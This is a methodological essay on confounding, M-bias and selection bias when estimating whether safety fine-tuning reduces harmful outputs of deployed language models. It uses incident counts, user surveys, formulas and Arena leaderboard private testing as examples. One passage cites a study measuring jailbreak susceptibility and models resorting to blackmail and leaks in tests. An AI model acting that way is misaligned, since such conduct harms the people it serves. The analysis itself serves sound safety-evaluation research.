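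Whether a developer publishes a model's weights is harder to classify. Nakao and Takemoto found a median violation rate of 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Part of such a gap can come from request filtering rather than training. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect safety scores entirely because their developers' services blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Developers can't filter requests this way when people run a model themselves, so closed weights affect Y by a path that doesn't pass through T.

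An arrow from open weights to T is also plausible. A developer that can't filter requests later might put more effort into training the model to refuse them, or less if it expects users to remove the refusals anyway. Caution probably influences the decision to publish, and users probably do too if important customers want to run the model on their own computers. With all these arrows, the covariate is the middle of a butterfly. If customers have no say, it is an ordinary confounder. If the developer decides only after testing the fine-tuned model, the decision is an effect of T and not a pre-treatment covariate.

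### Testing the incident count against an exact M

The incident count for the previous model remains the most natural candidate for an M-collider. In an exact M, the only arrows are the four that form the M and the one from T to Y.

The arrows from users are the easiest to support. U2 can include any difference in how people use a model, such as conversation length. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Conversation length also differs between services. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that real conversations averaged 1.6 pairs of user and assistant messages on the search assistant Perplexity, 7.5 on ChatGPT and 11.2 on Google's Gemini. The medians differ less, at one for Perplexity and three for the other two, so a minority of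 very long conversations accounts for much of the gap.

If long conversations led to incidents with the previous model and the same users still have long conversations, both U2 → M and U2 → Y are present. The number of users also affects M. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A service with ten times as many similar users would have ten times as many of these users, even if its model were equally safe. An analyst should therefore count incidents per conversation where the data allow.

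The arrows from caution are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Caution can also reduce harm through filters, which adds the open path T ← U1 → filters → Y. The perfect scores in AIR-BENCH Live show that filters can have a large effect, so an exact M is unlikely unless the analyst can measure harm without the filters.

### Three forms of entanglement

The exact M also fails if a developer's choices and its users are entangled. Write S for a shared cause of caution and user type. Each form of entanglement then adds a back-door path:

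- Shared cause: T ← U1 ← S → U2 → Y
- Training in response to users: T ← U2 → Y
- Training in response to incidents: T ← M ← U2 → Y

No two arrowheads meet on any of these paths, so all three are open and bias the comparison without adjustment.

The market a developer serves is one shared cause, and surveys support the arrow from market to users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Users bought 28% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT, and employers or schools provided the rest. Anthropic's Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users but for 33% of those who used AI for coding. People who mainly used Claude were also younger, averaging 33 years old, compared with 42 for Gemini.

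Conversation records show similar differences. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with five assistants, 63.3% of requests to Perplexity sought information, compared with 34.2% of requests to ChatGPT. Claude had the largest share of requests for technical help, at 17.0%.

None of these surveys measures appetite for risky requests. Differences between user groups are not enough for entanglement, because users must differ even in an exact M for U2 to have any effect. Entanglement also requires those differences to correlate with caution, which the surveys don't measure.

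If people choose an assistant for its permissiveness, caution can itself be the shared cause, and the path is then T ← U1 → U2 → Y. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked users of seven assistants why they had chosen them. Users of xAI's Grok rated its content policy as the most important reason, at an average of 3.7 out of 5. Only 26 Grok users answered, and the researchers recruited mainly through online technology forums, so the result shows that such users exist but not how common they are.

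In the same survey, 82% of respondents used at least two assistants. Someone could use a cautious assistant for work and send risky requests to a permissive one, so two developers could share many users and still receive very different requests. U2 is therefore better treated as a property of the conversations a model receives than of its users.

**Training in response to users.** A developer that sees what its users ask for can train the next model accordingly. OpenAI describes doing this for conversations about mental health. It used data from real conversations, among other sources, to find where risks arose, then trained the model further and tested the result. The company estimates that undesired responses in these areas fell by 65% to 80%. Users who bring up such topics more often would give a developer more reason for this training and the model more opportunities to respond badly.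 U2 is then a direct common cause of T and Y.

If the unit of analysis is a conversation, the same path arises without any decision by the developer. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that the unmeasured traits that lead a user to pick a model can also affect its output or the user's rating of it. In their example, a reader who likes concise prose chooses a model known for it and then gives it a higher rating. Someone with a risky request may likewise pick a lightly fine-tuned model and then get a harmful answer.

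Depending on how developers and users are entangled, the comparison can overstate or understate the benefit of safety fine-tuning. If risky requests go to permissive developers, heavily fine-tuned models receive milder requests and look safer than their training has made them. If developers with risky users respond with more training, heavily fine-tuned models receive riskier requests and look less safe than they are.

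**Training in response to incidents.** OpenAI's published statements also support the arrow M → T. In August 2025 it wrote about "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises and said it was working on an update to the model. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI deployed an updated default model on 3 October, less than six weeks later. In a later statement about lawsuits over harm to users, it said that it continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise and respond to distress. The incidents were probably not the only reason for the update, since the company had already been working on the problem. All of this evidence comes from one developer's statements about itself.

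Besides changing the model's training, the company expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. These measures can reduce harm in use even if the training stays the same, so the incidents also affected Y through them. The incident count therefore has arrows to both T and Y, which makes it the middle covariate of a butterfly structure.

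An analyst could try to rule out M → T by counting only incidents that became public after the current model's fine-tuning ended, since press reports of them can't have prompted the training. But the developer may have seen the same problems earlier in its own logs, which would leave the path from users to training open.

Adjusting for the incident count then closes the path T ← M ← U2 → Y, where M passes on the influence of users to the training, but opens T ← U1 → M ← U2 → Y, where M is a collider. The estimate is biased with or without the adjustment. Without further assumptions, we can't determine whether adjusting makes the bias larger or smaller, because that depends on how strong the effects in the graph are. Cinelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a similar graph in which M affects the outcome instead of the treatment.

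## Calculating the bias with and without adjustment

If every effect in the graph is linear, an analyst can calculate the bias with and without adjustment from the strengths of the arrows. Linear means that one more unit of a cause always changes the result by the same amount, whatever the values of the other causes. Ding and Miratrix derived the formulas for this case, and an analyst can put guesses about developers and users into them to see when adjusting for the incident count would help.

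### The formulas

Rescale every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1. The strength of an arrow is then the number of standard deviations by which the second variable changes when the first goes up by one standard deviation. The formulas need five numbers:

- a, the strength of U1 → T
- b, the strength of U1 → M
- c, the strength of U2 → M
- d, the strength of U2 → Y
- ρ, the correlation between U1 and U2

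In the incident example, ρ is one way to measure entanglement. It is negative if cautious developers tend to have users with mild requests, positive if they tend to have users with risky ones, and zero in an exact M.

The variables arise as follows:

M = bU1 + cU2 + noise
T = aU1 + noise
Y = dU2 + noise

T has no effect on Y here, so any nonzero estimate is bias. A real effect would add the same amount to the estimates with and without adjustment and leave the biases unchanged.

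For M to have variance 1, its noise must have variance 1 − b² − c² − 2bcρ. Ding and Miratrix's printed equation lacks the last term, so it is right only when ρ is zero. Their results hold with the correct noise variance.

The covariances follow from the three equations:

Cov(T, Y) = adρ
Cov(T, M) = ab + acρ
Cov(M, Y) = cd + bdρ

T has variance 1, so a regression of Y on T alone gives a coefficient of Cov(T, Y). The unadjusted bias is therefore adρ, which is zero if caution and users' tastes are unrelated.

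Adjusting for M means adding it to the regression. The standard formula for the coefficient of T in a regression with two explanatory variables is

[Cov(T, Y)Var(M) − Cov(M, Y)Cov(T, M)] / [Var(T)Var(M) − Cov(T, M)²]

With all variances equal to 1, this becomes

[adρ − (cd + bdρ)(ab + acρ)] / [1 − (ab + acρ)²]

and multiplying out the top line gives the adjusted bias:

ad[ρ(1 − b² − c² − bcρ) − bc] / [1 − (ab + acρ)²]

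In an exact M, where ρ = 0, only −abcd / [1 − (ab)²] remains.

This last formula reproduces the earlier example with four kinds of developer. There, caution fully determined the fine-tuning (a = 1), and users determined all the variation in harm that fine-tuning did not (d = 1). Caution and users affected the incident count equally but in opposite directions (b = −0.71 and c = 0.71). The formula gives a bias of 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 extra harmful output per 1,000 conversations for each standard deviation of fine-tuning. Heavy and light fine-tuning are two standard deviations apart, so adjusting adds 2 to the true effect of −1, giving the same misleading +1 as the comparison at 20 incidents.

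### Moderate effects produce little M-bias

Few real variables determine one another so completely. When the arrows are weaker, M-bias shrinks quickly because it is roughly the product of four numbers below 1. Ding and Miratrix calculate that if all four arrows have strength 0.3, the bias is −0.008. One standard deviation more of the treatment would then seem to lower the outcome by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. The same formula gives these values for other strengths:

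| Strength of all four arrows | M-bias |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | −0.008 |
| 0.5 | −0.067 |
| 0.6 | −0.149 |
| 0.7 | −0.316 |

At a strength of 0.7, U1 and U2 determine M almost completely. Ding and Miratrix consider such near-deterministic systems rare in the social sciences.

Confounding is usually a product of fewer numbers, so it shrinks more slowly. In a butterfly structure, M also affects the treatment with strength e and the outcome with strength f. If U1 and U2 are independent, the unadjusted bias is

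ef + abf + cde

The term ef is confounding by M itself. The other two come from the paths T ← U1 → M → Y and T ← M ← U2 → Y. Adjusting for M removes all three and leaves only M-bias:

−abcd / [1 − (ab + e)²]

If all six arrows have strength 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. Adjusting opens a new path but still reduces the size of the bias by about 97%.

Simulations have given similar results. In *Implications of M bias in epidemiologic studies*, Liu, Brookhart and colleagues (2012) simulated large medical studies with a binary treatment, outcome and collider. Across 178 scenarios, they varied how common the variables were and how strongly they were related. In the scenarios they considered realistic, M-bias lowered the estimate by 2% to 5%. The bias exceeded 15% when one or both unmeasured factors raised the risk of the collider at least eightfold. When the collider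 was also a confounder, not adjusting for it in order to avoid M-bias could bias the estimate by more than 20%.

### Putting numbers on the incident example

The arrow strengths below are invented, because the analyst of deployed models has no measurements of them. Caution strongly increases safety fine-tuning (a = 0.8) and moderately reduces incidents with the previous model (b = −0.5). Users' appetite for risky requests moderately increases those incidents (c = 0.5) and harmful outputs from the current model (d = 0.5). A positive bias makes safety fine-tuning look less protective than it is.

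| Scenario | Bias without adjustment | Bias with adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact M (ρ = 0) | 0 | +0.119 |
| Cautious developers have slightly milder users (ρ = −0.1) | −0.04 | +0.100 |
| Cautious developers have milder users (ρ = −0.3) | −0.12 | +0.067 |
| Cautious developers have much milder users (ρ = −0.6) | −0.24 | +0.027 |
| Cautious developers have riskier users (ρ = +0.3) | +0.12 | +0.183 |
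| ρ = 0, but risky users prompt more fine-tuning (U2 → T of 0.3) | +0.15 | +0.227 |
| ρ = 0, but incidents prompt more fine-tuning (M → T of 0.3) | +0.075 | +0.101 |

In the exact M, the unadjusted estimate is unbiased, and adjusting introduces a bias of 0.119 standard deviations. If one more standard deviation of safety fine-tuning lowered harm by 0.1 standard deviations, the adjusted estimate would be about +0.02, and the analyst would conclude that fine-tuning has no effect or slightly increases harm.

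If people with risky requests choose permissive developers, ρ is negative and the unadjusted comparison overstates the benefit. Adjusting gives the smaller bias when ρ is below about −0.21. At −0.1 the unadjusted estimate is still less biased, even though its assumption of no entanglement is false.

For the negative correlations in the table, one estimate overstates the benefit and the other understates it, so the true effect lies between them. This pattern depends on the chosen strengths. If b were −0.3 and c were 0.3, a correlation of −0.3 would give a bias of −0.12 without adjustment and −0.066 with it, so both estimates would overstate the benefit.

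The value of ρ below which adjusting reduces the bias also depends heavily on how noisy the incident count is. Suppose luck and press attention account for so much of the count that b and c are halved, to −0.25 and 0.25. M-bias in the exact M then falls from 0.119 to 0.026, because it depends on the product of b and c, and adjusting reduces the bias whenever ρ is below about −0.03. If either caution or users have no influence on the count (b = 0 or c = 0), Ding and Miratrix's formulas imply that adjusting never increases the bias.

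#### When the developer responds to users or incidents

The table's last two rows keep caution and users' tastes independent but let the developer react. If it fine-tunes more because its users make risky requests, U2 affects T directly. With g for the strength of that arrow, the bias is dg without adjustment, and with adjustment it is

[dg − cd(ab + cg)] / [1 − (ab + cg)²]

Ding and Miratrix studied this arrow in a well-known dispute over whether to adjust for seat-belt use when estimating the effect of smoking on lung cancer. Seat-belt use may reflect both a person's attitude to social norms (U1) and their attitude to health (U2), and the attitude to health could also affect whether they smoke. When all arrows were positive and equally strong, adjusting for seat-belt use always gave the smaller bias.

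In the incident example, adjusting instead raises the bias from 0.15 to 0.227 because of the sign of b. If caution raised the incident count, perhaps because cautious developers report more of their incidents, b would be +0.5 and adjusting would cut the bias from 0.15 to 0.02.

If the developer responds to the incidents themselves, adjusting removes the bias of 0.075 that this response causes but introduces M-bias of 0.101.

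An arrow from M to Y completes the butterfly. With e still at 0.3, the unadjusted bias is only 0.045 if news of incidents attracts people who want to break the next model (f = 0.3), because the three terms partly cancel. It is 0.105 if incidents instead lead the developer to add crisis hotlines or reminders to take breaks (f = −0.3). The adjusted bias is 0.101 in both cases, since f does not appear in its formula. Adjusting therefore more than doubles the bias when f = 0.3 and barely changes it when f = −0.3. When the six arrows were equal and positive, adjusting removed nearly all of the bias.

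#### Heavy against light fine-tuning

So far T has been a continuous intensity. An analyst who can only sort models into heavily and lightly fine-tuned ones has a binary treatment. Ding and Miratrix handle this by supposing that a model counts as treated when an underlying intensity exceeds a threshold α, and that all the other variables follow normal distributions. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold, and let η be φ divided by the product of the treated and untreated shares. The unadjusted bias is adρη, and the adjusted bias is

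adη[ρ(1 − b² − c² − bcρ) − bc] / [1 − (ab + acρ)²φη]

Their printed general formula has an extra ρ multiplying the denominator. This must be a mistake, because it would make the denominator zero in an exact M, and their separate formula for that case doesn't include it.

With equal numbers of treated and untreated models, φ is about 0.40 and η about 1.60. In the incident example with an exact M, adjustment then biases the estimated difference between heavily and lightly fine-tuned models by +0.18 standard deviations. With ρ = −0.3, the bias is −0.19 without adjustment and +0.09 with it. These biases are larger than those for a continuous treatment mainly because going from light to heavy fine-tuning changes the treatment by two standard deviations, so the choice between the estimates hardly changes.

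### Why the signs matter

Ding and Miratrix concluded that adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases. In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Judea Pearl (2015) accepted their analysis but disagreed with their conclusion, arguing that M-bias can be about as large as the confounding that adjustment is meant to remove.

Pearl compared the M-bias in an exact M with the unadjusted bias that a correlation of ρ would cause. The ratio of their sizes is bc / (ρ[1 − (ab)²]). If a, b, c and ρ all lie between 0.2 and 0.3, M-bias is 20% to 30% as large as the confounding, and if they lie between 0.6 and 0.7, it is 69% to 92% as large. Pearl gives 94% to 137% for the stronger range, but that calculation omits the square on ab. The corrected figures still support the claim that the two biases are comparable when the arrows are strong.

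In practice, an analyst must choose between adjusting and not adjusting at the same value of ρ, as Ding and Miratrix (2015) replied in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*. If the analyst adjusts, both sources of bias are present, and the numerator of the adjusted formula contains ρ, from the entanglement, and −bc, from the collider. These terms have opposite signs and partly cancel if bcρ is positive, but have the same sign and add up if it is negative.

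With a, b, c and ρ all equal to 0.2, adjusting leaves 71% of the unadjusted bias. If b is −0.2 instead, the formula gives a 13% increase in bias, not the roughly 17% stated in the reply. Pearl's broader claim that adjusting increases the bias whenever bcρ is negative is too strong. With a, c and ρ at 0.5 and b at −0.1, adjusting still removes 13% of the bias, because M then mostly measures U2 and is hardly a collider.

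Ding and Miratrix accepted that M-bias is likely to be large when bcρ is negative, but thought that bcρ would rarely be negative. It is negative only if the two unmeasured factors are positively correlated but affect M in opposite directions, or are negatively correlated but affect M in the same direction. Ding and Miratrix found no such case among the published examples they surveyed.

Adjusting for the incident count could easily increase the bias. Caution reduces incidents and risky users increase them, so b and c have opposite signs. If developers with risky users become more cautious, ρ is positive and bcρ is negative. Adjusting then raises the bias from 0.12 to 0.183, as in the table. If risky users move to permissive developers instead, ρ is negative and the two biases partly cancel. An analyst therefore needs to know which of these two processes is stronger.

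Better reporting by cautious developers would reverse the advice again. If caution raises the count (b = +0.5) and cautious developers have milder users (ρ = −0.3), the bias is −0.12 without adjustment and −0.183 with it. Both estimates overstate the benefit of safety fine-tuning, the adjusted one by more. With b = −0.5 and the same ρ, the bias with adjustment was +0.067.

### A wider range of strengths

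Many of Ding and Miratrix's comparisons gave several arrows the same strength and sign. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, let every arrow independently take values from −0.9 to 0.9. He calculated the bias with and without adjustment for every combination that leaves each variable with variance 1. There were 3.5 million such combinations for the M with correlated causes, 2.6 million for the butterfly, and 26.8 million for a butterfly whose causes are also correlated.

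The table shows how often adjusting changed the size of the bias by at least 0.05.

| Structure | Adjusting clearly better | Little difference | Adjusting clearly worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M with correlated U1 and U2 | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Butterfly with independent U1 and U2 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Butterfly with correlated U1 and U2 | 50% | 41% | 9% |

Thoemmes confirmed Ding and Miratrix's advice for the butterfly but not for the M with correlated causes. In that structure, adjusting gave the smaller bias in 56% of combinations, often by a trivial amount, but when it made a clear difference, it more often increased the bias.

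Adjusting when it is the wrong choice can also add a lot of bias. In the butterfly with correlated causes, adjusting increased the bias by an average of 2.42 standard deviations in the combinations where it was clearly worse, and reduced it by an average of 0.23 where it was clearly better. The increase can be this large because the denominator of the adjusted formula approaches zero when M and T are almost perfectly correlated. Models with the same M then differ little in T, so a slight remaining association with Y produces a huge coefficient.

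These percentages count combinations on a grid and are not the chances an analyst faces with real data, where strengths of 0.9 are presumably much rarer than strengths of 0.1. Thoemmes himself calls the graphs toy models. The percentages do show that a general preference for adjusting depends partly on which strengths and signs one considers typical. The incident example is among the 13% of combinations in which adjusting is clearly worse when ρ is 0, −0.1 or +0.3, and among the 6% in which adjusting is clearly better when ρ is −0.3.

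### Strong developer effects

The reassuring results mostly assume that the effects along the arrows are moderate. That assumption is more natural when U1 is one of many influences on a person's behaviour than when it is the policy of a company that decides how all its models are trained. The same policy can shape both the previous model, whose incidents the analyst counts, and the current model, whose fine-tuning the analyst studies. Both a and b could then be large.

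Some evidence suggests that developers' policies last across model generations. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models in the same family refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones at similar rates, across generations and sizes. On ToxiGen, a test using statements about demographic groups, Meta's Llama models refused too many harmless requests and almost never produced unsafe text. Unwarranted refusals rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Alibaba's Qwen models had few unwarranted refusals in every generation tested. The paper attributes these differences more to developers' post-training safety objectives than to model size, though models in a family also share much of their pretraining data.

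Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how strong such effects could be. If a single lasting trait such as caution explained all the variation they attributed to the developer (34% for blackmail and leaks, 57% for jailbreaks), its correlations with the results would be the square roots of these shares, 0.58 and 0.75. Both correlations are probably too high, since chance inflates the shares and caution is unlikely to be the only trait involved. They also reflect how the models behave rather than how much safety fine-tuning the models received, and Nakao and Takemoto's open-weight families hardly differed. Setting a to 0.8 is therefore a strong but not absurd assumption.

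If a were 0.3 instead of 0.8, M-bias in the incident example would be 0.038 instead of 0.119. Strong developer effects therefore weaken the claim that M-bias is negligible. They don't by themselves make it better to leave out the incident count, because a also multiplies the unadjusted bias, adρ. If a alone rises, both biases grow almost in proportion to it. Whether to adjust for the count depends mostly on how b and c compare with ρ, that is, on whether the count is more strongly related to caution and users than those two are to each other.

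### When the effects are not linear

The linear model excludes interactions, in which the effect of one cause depends on another. But caution might have the largest effect when users make risky requests, since there is otherwise little to prevent.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derived the bias without ruling out interactions. Take two independent causes of a collider, each either present or absent. Let p11 be the probability of the collider when both causes are present, p10 and p01 the probabilities when only one is, and p00 the probability when neither is. Among cases in which the collider occurred, the odds ratio between the causes is

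(p00 × p11) / (p10 × p01)

An odds ratio of 1 means that the causes are unrelated, a ratio above 1 means that they tend to occur together, and a ratio below 1 means that they tend to exclude each other. The ratio is 1 if and only if the two causes' effects on the probability combine by multiplication.

For a version of the incident example, let M be whether the developer's previous model had a major incident, with these invented probabilities:

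| | Mild requests | Risky requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careless developer | 20% | 60% |
| Cautious developer | 10% | 30% |

Caution halves the probability of a major incident for both kinds of users. Among developers that had a major incident, the odds ratio between caution and risky requests is (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 1, so comparing only these developers introduces no M-bias. Among developers without one, the odds ratio is (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.4), or about 1.6. This group excludes most careless developers with risky users, because they had incidents, so caution is associated with risky requests within it. Comparing only developers without a major incident would therefore make safety fine-tuning look less protective than it is.

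Changing one cell can reverse the direction of the bias. If cautious developers with risky users had a 50% chance of an incident, the odds ratio among developers with incidents would be about 1.7. If they had a 20% chance, it would be about 0.7, and safety fine-tuning would look too protective in that group. In both versions, caution reduces incidents and risky users increase them, so the directions of the arrows don't determine the direction of the bias within a group.

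Other causes of the collider weaken the bias, as they do in the linear model. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a party of 100 guests, where 50 eat tainted sandwiches and 10 have the flu, independently of what they eat. If the sandwiches and the flu always cause a fever and nothing else does, then among the feverish guests the flu is 90 percentage points less common in those who ate the sandwiches. If a fifth of the guests with neither cause also develop a fever, the gap shrinks to 26 points. Incidents that have nothing to do with caution or users' tastes would weaken M-bias in the same way.

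Interactions can also make M-bias large when the correlations look harmless. In *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025) constructed an example they describe as extreme. U1 and U2 are coin tosses, with a 60% chance of heads for U1 and 40% for U2, and the covariate records only whether the two tosses differ. The treatment matches U1 nine times out of ten. It lowers the probability of the outcome from 90% to 10% if U2 is heads, and raises it from 10% to 90% if U2 is tails.

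With these probabilities, the treatment raises the chance of the outcome by 0.16 on average. An unadjusted comparison also gives 0.16, but adjusting for the covariate reduces the estimate to 0.06. The paper prints both results with a minus sign, but its probabilities imply positive ones. The covariate's correlation with each coin is only about 0.2 in absolute value, so the formula for an exact linear M predicts almost no bias.

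No realistic incident count works like this, because cautious developers with mild users would need to have as many incidents as careless developers with risky users. A covariate that measures how well a developer and its users suit each other would come closer. For example, many customers might leave for a competitor both when a cautious developer has risky users and when a permissive developer has users who want strict safeguards. The number of customers who leave could then have almost no correlation with caution, and an analyst who checked only that correlation would miss the M-structure.

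## Checking how models and conversations entered the sample

An analyst can adjust for a collider before choosing any covariates, because restricting a sample is a form of adjusting. In the school example, looking only at the admitted pupils was enough to link two unrelated talents. Every sample of deployed models is restricted to models that their developers decided to publish. Many datasets also include only models that appeared on a leaderboard or had enough users, or only conversations that users agreed to share.

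A gate creates M-bias only if it comes before the safety fine-tuning and both the developer's caution (U1) and its users' appetite for risky requests (U2) affect which cases pass. The graph then contains the path T ← U1 → gate ← U2 → Y, and restricting the sample to cases that passed opens that path. If the gate comes later, the fine-tuning or the harm itself can affect which cases pass, and the comparison can then have post-treatment bias instead.

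| Gate | Unmeasured factors behind it | Timing | How fine-tuning can affect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication of the model | Developer's caution, commercial pressure | After | A safer model does better in internal tests |
| Entry to a leaderboard | Developer's resources, quality of the model, luck in the votes | After | Refusals may cost votes |
| Minimum number of users | Marketing, users' tastes | After | Refusals may drive users away |
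| Consent to share conversations | Users' concern for privacy, how the developer asks for consent | After, if users decide about each conversation | Users may react to the answer they got |

Any of these gates can also come before the fine-tuning, if the analyst chooses developers by what happened to their previous models. For example, a study of current models might include only developers whose last model reached a million users.

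### The decision to publish

König and colleagues draw the decision to publish as a collider in their causal graph of research on public models. In their example, a developer privately tests many variants of a model on a benchmark and publishes the best score. A high published score is then more likely to come from a developer that could run many private tests, which makes that developer's training choices look better than they are. König and colleagues call this selection bias, a term they use only for associations that come from conditioning on a collider, though some older work also uses it for confounding.

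The gate in this graph depends on the measured outcome, so the structure is not an M, but it can still badly distort an estimate. In the incident example, the heavily fine-tuned models had 1 or 3 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations and the lightly fine-tuned ones had 2 or 4. If every developer ran a trial first and withheld any model with more than 3, the model with 4 would be missing from the sample. Both groups would then average 2, and safety fine-tuning would seem to have no effect.

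Now suppose only the cautious developers run a trial, and they withhold any model with more than 2. This removes the model with 3 from the sample, so the averages become 1 and 3, and the apparent benefit is twice the true one. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which developers withhold models and how strict they are, which outsiders rarely know.

### Private tests on a leaderboard

The best-documented case concerns the voting site Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 of the site's comparisons between anonymous models from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta tested its variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes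 on the same leaderboard.

The site published scores only for models that became public. LMArena described the private tests as a way for companies to learn what to release, so the votes can influence which variant a company releases.

If a developer tests N variants and releases the one with the highest score, Singh and colleagues approximate its expected lead over an average variant as

√(σ²true + σ²noise) × √(2 ln N)

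where σtrue is the spread of real quality among the variants and σnoise is the spread that comes from chance in the votes.

Estimates of this gain vary widely. The paper's summary of its findings gives about 100 points from ten variants in a simulation, but its detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. If scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure requires a spread of about 65 points among the variants and the second a spread of about 27. If the variants are identical, their scores differ only by chance, with a spread of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The formula then gives 18 points from 50 variants, but it is an approximation, and the exact expected maximum is about 14. Arena disputed the figure of 100 and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decided votes, and a lead of 11 means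 just under 52%.

Singh and colleagues also submitted real variants. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

Much of the dispute is about whether real differences between variants should count as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the leaderboard's technical note on the simulation, objects that the simulation mixes these differences with noise, and argues that a benchmark should help developers select their best model. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know how good the released model is, since fresh votes eventually remove the noise. But it doesn't help an analyst estimate the effect of a type of training. If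 one developer releases the best of 27 variants and another releases its only one, the gap between the two models includes the benefit of having a choice, which more votes won't remove.

If refusals reduce a model's votes, a developer that selects by votes will also tend to release its less heavily fine-tuned variants. The heavily fine-tuned models it does release will tend to be unusually capable in other ways. Entry is then a common effect of the treatment and capability, so comparing only the models that entered opens the path T → entry ← capability → Y.

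The leaderboard has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, a score based on pre-release votes stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Under the earlier LMArena *Leaderboard Policy*, scores got such a label only if more than ten models had gone through pre-release tests in parallel. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

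But Arena has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Developers may still test several variants, withdraw them, and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues also proposed a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, but the only limit given in Arena's rules is the capacity of its system. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 private pre-release tests, alongside just over 400 public models.

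Models can also drop out of the sample later. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by spring 2025, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. About 87% of the open-weight models had disappeared without announcement. An analyst who used only recent votes would lose most of them, including some that could have served as lightly fine-tuned controls.

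Analysts can create a similar problem by studying only the top of a ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score selects for favourable noise as well as ability, even if nobody tested anything in private. The ten highest-scoring models on a safety benchmark are therefore probably a little less safe than their scores suggest.

### Enough users, and users who share

Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. Analysts of usage logs apply a similar minimum when they drop models with too few conversations for a precise estimate.

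Safety fine-tuning can push a model's traffic below the minimum. In the earlier example of departing users, heavy fine-tuning cut a developer's traffic from 12,000 conversations a day to 8,000. With a minimum of 10,000, the model would have been in the sample only with light fine-tuning. The heavily fine-tuned models that stay above the minimum will tend to be those whose users seldom made risky requests, so heavy fine-tuning will look more protective than it is.

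As with the user mix, taking the number from the previous model avoids this but can produce an M-structure, because caution may have attracted business customers to that model and its users' tastes may have affected how quickly it spread.

Consent depends on the user's concern for privacy and on what the conversation was about. People may be less willing to share a risky request than a cooking question. Users who decide after each conversation may be reacting to the answer, whereas those who decide once, when they open an account, can't be reacting to a model that the developer hasn't trained yet.

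Suppose users share conversations with harmful answers half as often as other conversations, whichever model they used. A lightly fine-tuned model with 3 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations then has about 1.5 per 1,000 in the shared log, and a heavily fine-tuned model with 2 has about 1. Selection halves the difference but barely changes the ratio. By Nguyen and colleagues' rule, the odds ratio between treatment and outcome is unchanged here because the two have multiplicative effects on the chance of inclusion. If users withheld one model's harmful answers more often than the other's, the ratio would change too.

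Even after users consent, the platform decides what to release. Singh and colleagues assembled about 2 million public comparisons from Chatbot Arena, but 90% of them lacked the prompts and answers needed to count harmful outputs.

### When a gate links its causes

To check whether a gate creates an association between its causes, an analyst can calculate Nguyen and colleagues' odds ratio for a collider, using the probabilities of entering the sample.

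Suppose an analyst takes a list of developers from a public register of incidents with their previous models. Cautious developers are more likely to be on it because they report their own incidents, and developers with risky users because they have more incidents to report. The register predates the current model's fine-tuning, so this is an M. Here are two sets of invented probabilities:

| Chance of being on the register | Cautious, risky users | Cautious, mild users | Careless, risky users | Careless, mild users | Odds ratio |
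| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each factor doubles the chance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Either factor alone triples it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

In the first case, (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 1, so caution stays unrelated to risky users among the listed developers, and the selection causes no bias.

In the second case, the odds ratio is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.44. Either factor alone makes a listing likely, and adding the other makes little difference. If there are 100 developers of each of the four kinds, the register has 140 cautious developers, of whom 80 (57%) have risky users, and 80 careless ones, of whom 60 (75%) have risky users. Releasing only a random tenth of the register would leave the odds ratio the same on average.

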